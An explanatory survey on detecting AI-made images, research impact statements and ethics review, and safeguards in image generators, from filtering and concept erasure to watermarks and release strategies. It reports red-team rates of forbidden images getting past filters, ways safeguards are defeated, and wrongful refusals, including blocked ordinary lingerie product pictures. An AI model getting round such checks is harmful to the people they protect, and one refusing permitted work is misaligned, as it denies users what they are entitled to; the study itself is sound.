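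General-purpose vision-language models did better than the specialised detectors, averaging 73.1%. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. These models can use knowledge of the world. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign survived the wildfire. They also use captions and visible watermarks. The share they caught fell by 45 percentage points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. Some models' training data may also have included the fakes or articles debunking them.

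Small edits are the hardest to detect. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the result as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems, and none both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. Most of an edited picture still comes from a real camera, so the edit has little effect on a score for the whole image.

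*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how detection changed over time. It used about 21,700 images from posts on X that users had corrected through Community Notes, half of them AI-generated and half real but misleadingly captioned. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general model, fell from 82% to 62%. The false alarm rates of the six systems tested stayed fairly steady, averaging between 15% and 31%. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels, since software did most of the labelling and agreed with human checks on about 91% of the images.

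### Must detection lose in the end?

Some researchers argue that detectors must eventually fail, however good they become. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, write p(x) for the density of photographs and q(x) for the density of a generator's images. If a share π_r of the images is real and a share π_f is generated, the best possible detector has an accuracy of

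∫ max{π_r p(x), π_f q(x)} dx

For each image, this detector picks whichever source is more likely. If the generator matches the distribution of real photographs exactly, the detector's accuracy equals the share of the more common source. With equal numbers of real and generated images, that is 50%, and more computing power cannot improve it.

The same reasoning gives a limit for imperfect generators. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) shows that, with equal numbers, the smallest possible error is

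(1 − TV) / 2, where TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose only three pictures are possible. Cameras produce them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a generator 40%, 30% and 30%. TV is then 0.1, so the best detector is right 55% of the time.

However, real generators may be much further from that limit than their pictures suggest, because tiny errors can add up across millions of pixels. Suppose some pattern appears in 50% of small areas in photographs and in 51% of those in generated images. The best detector would be right 50.5% of the time from one area, about 84% from 10,000 independent areas, and about 98% from 40,000, though no viewer could see the difference. Neighbouring areas are not independent in practice, so the gain would be smaller. Guidance also pulls the output of popular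 generators away from the distribution of photographs.

Experiments by Aczel and colleagues support this reply. They trained diffusion models on 19 datasets of small images, then trained detectors on each model's output. Fakes of very simple datasets were the hardest to detect, because the generator could copy the originals almost perfectly. On scans of organs, every detector became highly accurate when the resolution rose from 32 by 32 to 128 by 128 pixels. But each detector was tested on images from the same generator it had trained on, which is the easiest case.

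A different production process does not guarantee any minimum distance between real and generated images, as *Rethinking Visual Provenance* points out, so *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) goes too far in arguing that the two can always be told apart. Routine compression, applied in the same way to photographs and generated images, can never make them easier to separate and may destroy the small differences that a detector needs. Detection could therefore stop being useful on social media long before any generator matches the distribution of real photographs.

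### What a verdict can support

A detector that wrongly flags a photograph of a real attack as fake can discredit a genuine witness, and it gives those responsible for the attack an apparently neutral reason to dismiss the photograph. Where fakes are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct detections, as they can when street cameras are used to detect rare events.

In a newsroom, a positive result is a reason to look for the original photograph, contact whoever posted it and compare other pictures of the event. A negative result is weak evidence that an image is real, since specialised detectors missed almost three-quarters of the fakes in the collection by Yu and colleagues. It also doesn't show whether the caption is true. In the wider set of misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, 60% were real pictures with false captions and 16% were AI-generated, so even a perfect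 detector would have missed most of them. People who write Community Notes often link to answers from chatbots such as Grok as evidence that an image is AI-made, but in tests by Chrysidis and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast missed 48% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones.

A platform can combine results over many posts. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that checked millions of posts a day. If a creator posted large amounts of AI content, the platform showed their posts less to new and occasional users, though it exempted creators with high engagement. Showing a post less is a milder penalty than removing it or labelling it fake. If errors were independent, a detector with a 10% false alarm rate would almost never wrongly flag 15 of an honest photographer's 20 posts. But errors can cluster, and a detector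 like PGC could wrongly flag nearly every post by a wildlife photographer. The platform measured a small rise in views and sessions, which does not show how many creators it penalised by mistake.

Courts need more than a detector's score, because the strength of a verdict as evidence depends on the picture. One way to measure that strength is to divide the share of AI images that a detector flags by the share of real photographs it flags. For the detector B-Free, this ratio was about 12 in the tests by Yu and colleagues and only 1.9 on the images from X. If a court started with even odds, a "fake" verdict would raise the probability that the picture was AI-made to 92% using the first figure and 66% using the second. An expert would have to show which test's images are more like the picture in the case, including in how often they have been compressed or edited. The original camera file, testimony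 from the photographer, a watermark or a provenance record can provide evidence about that particular picture, whereas a detector's error rate is an average over many pictures.

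## Impact statements and ethics review in research

Many of the detectors and generators described so far began as research papers, and the researchers had little say over who would use them. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, began requiring every submission to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad (*Call For Papers*, 2020).

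The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could simply write that it did not apply. Reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone, but the organisers could reject one on ethical grounds, for example if its main purpose was to cause harm. Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that year, all with strong technical reviews, and the organisers rejected four of them.

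### Two statements about anomaly detection

Schirrmeister and colleagues, who showed that density scores mostly measure smoothness, wrote an impact statement of about 240 words. They expected anomaly detection to find medical problems earlier, and to make medical and driving systems safer by catching inputs unlike the training data. They also expected it to give people with large computers and a lot of data tighter control over everyone else. A health insurer could link unusual behaviour to higher costs, and a repressive government could use it to decide whom to watch more closely. They suggested that public understanding and regulation of the purposes of such systems might lead to better outcomes.

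This is better than most statements from that year, because it says who might do the harm and roughly how. The second example was also realistic, since police in Xinjiang were already doing something similar. But the statement doesn't explain how a model of tiny photographs could come to be used on an insurer's records, and it leaves the remedy entirely to other people. It also doesn't mention camera makers, although some of the team worked at Bosch, which sold security cameras at the time. Nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate.

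Le Lan and Dinh, who proved that even a perfect density can mislead, worried about detectors that fail. They warned that using a model on unusual cases can lead to dangerous behaviour and discriminatory outcomes, and that more data and computing power can hide a badly specified task. They also acknowledged that their proof shows bad actors how to manipulate a detector's results. A more accurate detector would reduce some of these harms, but it would make the insurer and the repressive government in the other statement more effective.

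Schirrmeister and colleagues overlooked a problem with their own training data. They trained their general model on 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators at MIT withdrew in the summer of 2020 after other researchers found slurs among its labels. The withdrawal came a few weeks after the submission deadline, so the authors could hardly have known when they first wrote their impact statement. But the final version was not due until October, and its impact statement does not mention the dataset. Elsewhere in the paper they say that nothing in principle prevents researchers from collecting such a general dataset, since it needs no labels and may even benefit from unclean data, but they don't discuss the consent of the people in the pictures.

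### Two statements about image generation

Ho, Jain and Abbeel published their diffusion paper at NeurIPS 2020. In its impact statement, they write that people could use generative models to fake pictures of prominent figures for political purposes, and that better models might remove the subtle flaws that still let software recognise generated images. They list data compression and creative uses in art, photography and music among the benefits.

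That was a good forecast of the technology. Generators became popular with artists, and detectors struggled with newer models. But the statement omits sexual images made without consent, the harm with the strongest evidence today. The company Deeptrace had already reported in 2019 that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were non-consensual pornography.

Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia also presented a way to train GANs on far fewer pictures that year. They argued that it improved efficiency without adding a fundamentally new capability, so it would probably not change the debate about surveillance, authenticity and privacy much. They did expect it to make training on custom collections easier, which would benefit work with pictures of tissue and tumours, for example. But the later models of named women show that efficiency can matter as much as a new capability if it changes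 who is able to do something.

### What the statements contained

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest was just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

They counted any statement over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to find out how many authors had declined the task. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, while those in language processing papers averaged 223, even without the GPT-3 paper. The shorter computer vision statements are a little surprising, given how much research in that field extracts data about people.

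Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. "Medical" appeared 238 times across the collection and "surveillance" 79 times. Ashurst and colleagues say that counting words is a crude method, because an author who mentions hospitals may be describing a benefit without using any positive word.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 impact statements and sorted their contents into themes. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, 24% raised bias, 21% robustness or reliability, 19% privacy and 10% the environment. Some authors left out harms, said there were none, or discussed only the effects on their own technical field. Such evasions are easier to find by reading than by counting words, but reading depends more on judgement.

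*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey with 50 responses, collected through research channels and social media, including 37 from people who had submitted papers. About 84% of the submitters wrote their broader impact statement without help from outside the team, and a large majority spent less than two hours on it. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. One respondent remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think about the effects of their work. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the thousands of authors who submitted papers that year.

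### From a statement to a checklist

The separate impact statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impacts. The organisers replaced the statement with a list of questions that also covered reproducibility and research ethics. Authors could discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. Authors could also use the extra page for other material, such as another experiment.

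The 2025 version, which Choi and colleagues reprint with their detector of AI-made images, gives disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of harmful uses. Authors should consider what happens when the technology works as intended, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it. The first case covers an insurer with an accurate detector, and the second covers much of what Le Lan and Dinh feared.

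Authors need to report a harm only if their work has a "direct path" to it. A paper that improves the quality of generative models should mention deepfakes, but one that introduces a generic method for optimising neural networks need not, even though the method could help people train deepfake generators faster. The suggested remedies include gated release (controlling who gets a model) and monitoring for misuse. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for language-processing conferences, suggests almost the same ones.

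The direct-path test spares authors pointless speculation, but it can also exempt work that later contributes to misuse. For example, Microsoft researchers introduced low-rank adaptation in 2021 as a generic method for adapting large language models with less compute. It had no obvious path to image abuse at the time, but it later made such abuse easier.

Researchers can also complete the checklist with very little effort. Choi and colleagues answer "Yes" to the question on broader impacts, with one sentence referring the reader to their conclusion. They mark the question on safeguards as not applicable because they release no high-risk data or model. The checklist allows both answers, and the second is reasonable for a detector, but a reader learns little from either.

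The NeurIPS (2026) handbook keeps this approach. Authors must complete the checklist but need no separate impact section, and reviewers should reward openness about possible harms. Under the accompanying code of ethics, researchers should check local law before collecting or analysing bulk surveillance data, and surveillance should not be used to predict race, gender or sexuality. Researchers should also disclose whether their method could help people commit fraud, harass others or impersonate public figures.

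### Which papers get an ethics review

Ethics review is separate from the checklist. Technical reviewers flag a paper that worries them, and ethics reviewers then comment on it. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the organisers can in extreme cases.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed figures. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The organisers rejected one paper and made acceptance conditional on changes for eight others, all of which they eventually accepted. Ethics review therefore decided the outcome, or set conditions on it, for about one submission in 1,000. The organisers describe the process as educational, so a low number of rejections is not a failure by their own standard.

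Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were responding to something real in the papers, but each committee missed most of the papers the other flagged.

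Ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, the published percentages imply that both reviewers saw a problem in about 39%, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed about the remaining 26% or so. Some of the papers without ethical problems had been sent to ethics review because a technical reviewer disliked how the results were presented.

Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged for ethics review. They also found papers that used withdrawn datasets, and Bengio and colleagues name Tiny Images as one that researchers kept using. This simple search found papers that expert readers had overlooked, which suggests that conferences should run one at the start.

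Later counts are higher, though they don't show whether the flagging improved. NeurIPS (2023) reports 502 flagged papers (3.77% of submissions), compared with 474 (4.37%) the year before. NAACL (2021) asked its technical reviewers to consider ethics questions for each paper, and they sent 8% of main-track submissions to ethics review. That is nearly three times the NeurIPS rate in the same year, but the gap may be due as much to differences in the instructions as to differences in the research. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that too many flags burden reviewers and can delay valuable work.

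Reviewers can probably judge problems with data more reliably than distant uses. They can check whether the people in a dataset agreed to be included, but can only guess what an insurer will do with an algorithm in five years. In the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track, reviewers flagged 81 papers and confirmed problems in 31, according to NeurIPS (2022). The concerns included consent, privacy, biometrics and collecting data from the web.

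### Can authors foresee the harm, and does it help to ask?

The case against impact statements is that researchers have to predict things they know little about. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said they weren't qualified to do it, and theorists found the exercise speculative. The history of low-rank adaptation supports this objection. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors also have reasons to discuss only harms that don't embarrass their employer, and about 38% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry. Only three of the 1,898 papers had an author based in Africa, so many of the people who might be affected had almost no part in describing the consequences.

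This is a strong argument against demanding accurate forecasts, but a weaker one against asking authors about impacts at all. Ho and colleagues foresaw political fakes, and the harm they left out was already well documented. They could have included it if they'd had a list of known harms and an hour with someone who works with victims. Authors want that kind of help. In the survey, 92% of respondents said examples of statements would have been most useful to them.

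Defenders of the practice hope that writing about harms will gradually become a normal part of research, and there are some signs of this. In 2020, 75% of theory papers included at least some discussion of impact, although their authors could have opted out. Le Lan and Dinh included a broader impact section in a journal article, where the NeurIPS requirement didn't apply. But a paragraph takes little effort to write, and one survey respondent expected authors to start copying from previous years' papers. A language model can now produce a plausible statement in seconds, so a statement's length is even weaker evidence that anyone thought about it.

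Changes to projects would be better evidence. Some authors made significant improvements after ethics review, according to Bengio and colleagues, but by then the experiments were mostly finished. Stanford University intervened earlier. Researchers could not receive money from an AI grant programme until they had described the risks to society and agreed with a panel of academics on ways to reduce them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) found that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt the process had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the margin of error runs from 37% to 77%, and researchers may be generous about a process that controls their funding. Still, this result is more promising than the conference figures, probably in large part because of the timing. A team that hasn't yet collected its data can choose a different dataset or decide not to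 film people.

Conferences also have limited power over what becomes public. NeurIPS allows authors to post a paper online before review, so a rejection may deny them prestige without keeping the method from the public. Impact statements and ethics review can improve how researchers handle data and release their models, but they do not bind companies that release image generators as products without submitting a paper, or insurers and police forces that use a published method.

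## Safeguards inside image generators and labels on their output

Suppose somebody uploads a photograph of a colleague to an image generator and asks for a version without clothes. The developer can block this request through its choice of training pictures, by training the finished model to avoid certain subjects, or by checking both the request and the resulting picture. If the generator still returns a picture, a label can help other people find out that it is AI-made.

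### Cleaning the training data

A generator trained without a certain kind of picture is usually worse at making one, so developers filter their training data. To find child abuse images, they use hash matching and classifiers, which both appear in *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build on its models. Hash matching compares each picture with lists of known abuse images. Resizing or compressing a picture barely changes its perceptual hash, a short code computed from the picture. Meta's PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, and two pictures normally count as a match if at most 31 bits differ. Hash matching finds only listed pictures, so developers add classifiers, which can flag new material but make more mistakes.

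LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion web links to captioned pictures, was not thoroughly filtered before Stable Diffusion's developers trained on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. It had found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

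The suspected abuse images made up about one in 1.8 million links in the dataset. Before the Stanford investigation, anti-abuse researchers had thought that generators produced such images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). David Thiel, who led the investigation, accepted that the abuse images might not add much to this ability, but argued that they probably had some influence, especially where pictures of the same victim appeared repeatedly. Developers therefore need to remove abuse images, but to prevent the combination they also have to keep either pornography or images of children out of the data.

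LAION took the dataset offline within days, and the investigators reported the original links to law enforcement. According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, LAION checked the dataset's links against lists of known abuse material, removed 2,236 links, and published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. One of the replacement's two versions also leaves out most other sexual content. The replacement did not change the models that developers had already trained or delete the pictures they had already downloaded.

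Filtering can also distort the data that remains. When OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2 in 2022, the word "woman" became 14% less common in the captions and "man" only 6% less common, because the filter discarded more pictures of women. The company had to compensate by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight.

### Training a concept out of a model

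Developers can also change a finished model. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used the same two noise estimates that generators combine to strengthen a prompt's influence, but pushed in the opposite direction. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy so that, when the prompt names the unwanted concept, its noise estimate matches

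ε_target = ε_without − η × (ε_with − ε_without)

where ε_with and ε_without are the frozen model's estimates with and without the prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. If they are 0.30 and 0.20, and η is 1, the target is 0.10. A user who then generates with the common guidance setting of 7.5 gets 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20), or −0.55, where the original model would have given 0.95. The prompt now steers the picture away from the concept.

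An image generator can be retrained to erase a concept using only the concept's name, without new pictures. To erase an artist's style, which mostly matters when a user names the artist, Gandikota and colleagues retrained the layers that link the picture to the prompt. For nudity, which can appear without anybody asking for it, they retrained the other layers. This second method has a wider effect, so it carries a greater risk of damaging related subjects. For example, the model may become worse at drawing shoulders for anatomy textbooks.

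Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX generators, combines these methods in a model that people can download. Its model card for FLUX.2, released in November 2025, describes filtering pornography and known abuse images out of the training data, then several rounds of further training to suppress sexual images of children and of people who did not consent. The company also supplies filters for requests and finished pictures. The card says the model resisted harmful requests better than other leading open models, but gives no block rate.

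### Checking the request and the picture

A company that runs the generator on its own servers can check every request. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says a language model first decides whether the request breaks the company's rules. A second model, trained to reason about those rules, then examines any uploaded picture together with the text, and later the finished image. Checking picture and text together matters because each can be harmless alone. A holiday photograph of a colleague is harmless, and so is "put her in lingerie" when an illustrator is drawing an invented character, but combining the two would sexualize a real person.

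The best figures on how the checks work together come from OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Images 2.0. The company wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and measured each check separately. The model made a forbidden image for 685 of them. The check on requests would have caught 529 of these, and the check on pictures 598. Together they would have caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27. If the two checks had failed independently, they would both have missed only about 20, so their failures overlap slightly more than chance would produce.

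A product with a lower catch rate can be just as safe if it generates fewer forbidden images. In "thinking" mode, where the system reasons before it draws, the two checks caught only 87.5% of forbidden images. But this mode produced far fewer of them, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. Both modes let through a forbidden image on slightly under 1% of the prompts.

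OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both wrongful refusals and failures to block unsafe output, so the two can be compared, at least for the 2025 generator.

| System and test | Forbidden image got through | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompts from human testers, without refusals by the chat model | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o, the same prompts, with refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
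| GPT-4o, realistic prompts, all safeguards | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Images 2.0, adversarial prompts, April 2026 | 0.9% | Not reported |
| Images 2.0, adversarial prompts, September 2026 | 1.64% | Not reported |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst, same September test | 1.09% | Not reported |
| Images 2.5 Flare, same September test | 1.41% | Not reported |

Letting the chat model refuse requests cut the first error by about a third but more than doubled the second. Nobody outside the company can tell from the 2026 cards whether the low rates of forbidden images came with a similar rise in the second error. Comparing rates across cards is also risky, because the rate for Images 2.0 almost doubled from one test to the next. In the September test, none of the differences in forbidden images between the new models and the old one was statistically significant. Sexual images got through on 0.52% of the relevant prompts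 for Sunburst and 1.04% for Flare. The worst category was help with wrongdoing, at 2.86% and 3.27%.

All of these percentages depend on the prompts. If one request in 10,000 (an invented figure) were as hostile as the September test, about 4,400 forbidden images would get through each week at OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week. Wrongful refusals would be much more common, at nearly 3 million a week even if the rate were a tenth of the 2025 rate on realistic prompts.

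Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. For its 2025 generator, GPT-4o, OpenAI built a classifier to stop users editing photographs of children. In a test, it recognised 97% of the children, but about one in five of the pictures it labelled as photographs of children showed something else, and it failed to recognise 22% of the adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which seems right given the risk of altering a picture of a real child. GPT-4o also refused to imitate living artists by name, which partly addressed the complaint of painters like Greg Rutkowski. But OpenAI loosened its rule on public figures, which its earlier generators had tried to block altogether. GPT-4o could depict adult politicians, for satire among other things, unless they opted out.

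Safeguards can obstruct legitimate work in particular trades. Somebody who works in lingerie and sleepwear reports in *Nano Banana Pro*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, that the generator kept blocking ordinary product pictures. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but a filter designed to stop users from undressing people in images would plausibly block such pictures too.

Outside testers get much worse results for other companies' image generators than OpenAI reports for its own. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a public benchmark. Nano Banana Pro tended to draw a milder version of what was requested. Seedream 4.5 either blocked a request or, when its filters missed it, drew something highly toxic.

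That does not mean OpenAI's products are many times safer, because the benchmark and OpenAI define unsafe images differently. The benchmark uses its own definition, and both generators did badly on violence and disturbing content. OpenAI counts only images that break its own rules, which for GPT-4o generally allowed violence in fiction and art. Under that method, a company can improve its score by loosening its rules. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and definition for every generator, and would include harmless requests to measure wrongful refusals.

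### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden signal in the pixels. In a simple, older kind, the owner adds a secret pattern of +1s and −1s to the picture, one number for each pixel. To read the mark, software subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If a picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50, the total is usually within about 50,000 of zero. The mark adds 1,000,000 to the total, 20 times that amount, while changing each pixel by no more than one brightness level out of 256.

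The watermark is harder to detect in smaller images. In a crop of 10,000 pixels, it raises the detector's score by only twice the score's typical variation. With a threshold that accepts one false positive in 1,000, the detector would find the watermark in only about 14% of such crops, even if the crop's position in the original image were known.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's system, learns its signal instead. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two networks trained together. The encoder f takes a picture x and returns a marked copy. The decoder g has to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones after a random disturbance τ, such as cropping, compression or a photo filter. Training minimises

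E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, d measures how different two pictures look and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε gives a tougher mark that people are more likely to notice. Google adds the mark after the picture is finished, so one decoder works for all its generators. The mark can also carry a short message, for example to distinguish one generator from another.

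To test whether people notice the mark, team members looked at pairs of pictures and tried to pick the marked one. The team's target was a success rate close to chance, between 40% and 60%. Outside raters instead looked for flaws in single pictures, which is closer to what users do. Logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs are the hardest to mark because they have little texture to hide a signal in.

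After training, Google sets the decoder's threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, with other systems at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-O missed the fewest marked pictures on average across many kinds of image alteration, and raters saw the least damage in its pictures. Even 0.1% would be too high for a platform that checks every picture, since a billion unmarked photographs would produce a million false positives.

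Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta report in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that their system detected over 90% of marked pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false-positive rate below one in a million. Their mark carries 48 bits. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time, so the probability that at least 41 match is about 3 in 10 million. This estimate assumes that the decoder's errors behave like coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues warn that estimates from such assumptions have proved misleading, so they measure the false-positive rate on large collections of real pictures.

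Watermarks are still much stronger evidence than an ordinary detector's result. A decoder that finds 90% of marked pictures with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags marked pictures 900 times as often as unmarked ones. The detector B-Free, at best, flagged AI images about 12 times as often as photographs. But a decoder can only find pictures whose makers marked them.

### How signed metadata works

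Provenance metadata is a record attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and works roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes down what it did, for example that it created the image and when.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a code that changes completely if anybody alters a single pixel.
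3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public key, compute the hash again and compare.

If somebody edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed entry that refers to the old one. A camera can also sign the first entry. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the picture is truthful, because a camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake image.

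Metadata gives more detail than a watermark but is easier to lose. Converting a file, taking a screenshot of it or uploading it to some websites can remove the metadata, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. OpenAI began attaching metadata to its pictures in 2024 and added the SynthID watermark in May 2026, along with a public tool that checks for both.

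### Why a missing label proves nothing

The tool draws no conclusion when it finds neither signal. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Content provenance*, lists the reasons: the picture may have lost its metadata, its watermark may have degraded, or it may come from an older model or another company's generator. The tool can also find only one signal, as in the documentation's example result, which has valid metadata but no detectable watermark.

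Finding no label on a picture is stronger evidence that it isn't AI-made when more generators add labels and more labels survive. If 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, half of those come from generators that add labels, and 80% of the labels survive, a check finds 80 labelled pictures. Of the other 920, 120 are AI-made, so finding no label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 20% to 13%. The chance would hardly fall at all for pictures from people who set out to deceive, because they can choose a generator that doesn't add labels.

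Readers may take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to judge false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The experiments used news headlines, so the effect of AI labels on pictures may be smaller or larger, but labelling only some fakes clearly risks making the others more convincing.

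### What extra effort prevents

People with enough skill and time can defeat all of these safeguards or put a false label on a genuine photograph. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove the safeguards that come with it. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks difficult and expensive, and whether that is enough depends on who is causing the harm.

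Checks on a company's own servers help most against people who would not make much effort. When X limited Grok's image feature to paying users, the number of images fell sharply. Publicity and the threat of investigation may have contributed, but much image abuse seems to depend on being easy. Teenagers who want a fake picture of a classmate probably would not make much effort either. People who use a company's server also risk getting caught. OpenAI rejects uploads that match known child abuse images, reports them to NCMEC and bans the account.

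The same checks do less against organised fraud. A gang that expects to take millions from its victims can spend a few days getting around them, or buy a tool from someone who already has. The effort required is also a poor barrier when one person can do the work for everyone else, as with the add-on models that offenders share on dark-web forums. For a downloadable model, a separate filter is the weakest protection because users can delete it. Filtering the training data is better because users can't restore the missing pictures by deleting a file. But they can still teach the model a new subject from a handful of examples, so filtering protects less than it did when adapting a model took expertise.

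Labels do the least to make deception harder, because a deceiver can avoid them by using another generator. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* makes the same point about OpenAI's labels, which cover only its own products.

### Who bears the cost of labels

Critics conclude that labels mainly burden honest people. An illustrator who uses a mainstream generator gets a mark on every picture, which may lose them clients or viewers, while a forger gets none. In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures in which it found signals from AI tools, and photographers similarly complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

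Defenders of watermarks reply that most misleading pictures don't come from careful forgers. The people who used AI to unmask the federal agent in Minneapolis, for instance, probably used whatever tool was available. A watermark could have shown a journalist within seconds that a generator had invented the face. It could also identify a joke image as AI-generated after people share it without its caption. The mark has very little effect on honest users, since it is invisible and software reads it only when somebody checks.

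The reply works well for hidden watermarks and signed records, but rather badly for a badge that looks the same on a retouched sky and an invented crime scene. C2PA records can list individual edits, so a platform that reads them could tell its users whether an image was retouched or invented.

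## Who gets the model: staged, restricted and open release

Anyone who has a model's weights can delete its filters, so who gets the model, and in what form, determines which of its other safeguards will last.

### From closed to open

An early public argument about how to release models concerned GPT-2, a language model. In 2019 OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while studying possible misuse with outside partners. This approach, called staged release, gives a developer time to react, but Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, so size was a crude way to control misuse.

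Shevlane proposed structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model in limited ways without giving them the file. The developer also prevents them from modifying or copying the model, since otherwise they could remove the limits. A developer can't publish only the harmless part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code had the whole chatbot, while the others couldn't generate any replies.

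*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, available to other programs through an API, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Separately, a developer can vet users, whether the model is hosted or downloadable. The table sorts the main options by what the developer can still do after release.

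| Who gets what | Example | Can monitor | Can change | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside | Google's Imagen in 2022 | All use | Everything | Everything |
| Anyone, on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Requests and pictures | Model, filters and rules | The model, or one user's access |
| Vetted users, on the developer's servers | DALL·E 2 in April 2022 | The same, with known users | The same | The same |
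| Vetted users, as a download | Stable Diffusion for researchers, August 2022 | Who received it | Future versions | Future downloads |
| Anyone, under a licence with use limits | Stable Diffusion after its public release | Downloads, and misuse that becomes public | Future versions | The official download page; it can also sue those who break the terms |
| Anyone, with no use limits | Qwen-Image | Downloads | Future versions | The official download page |

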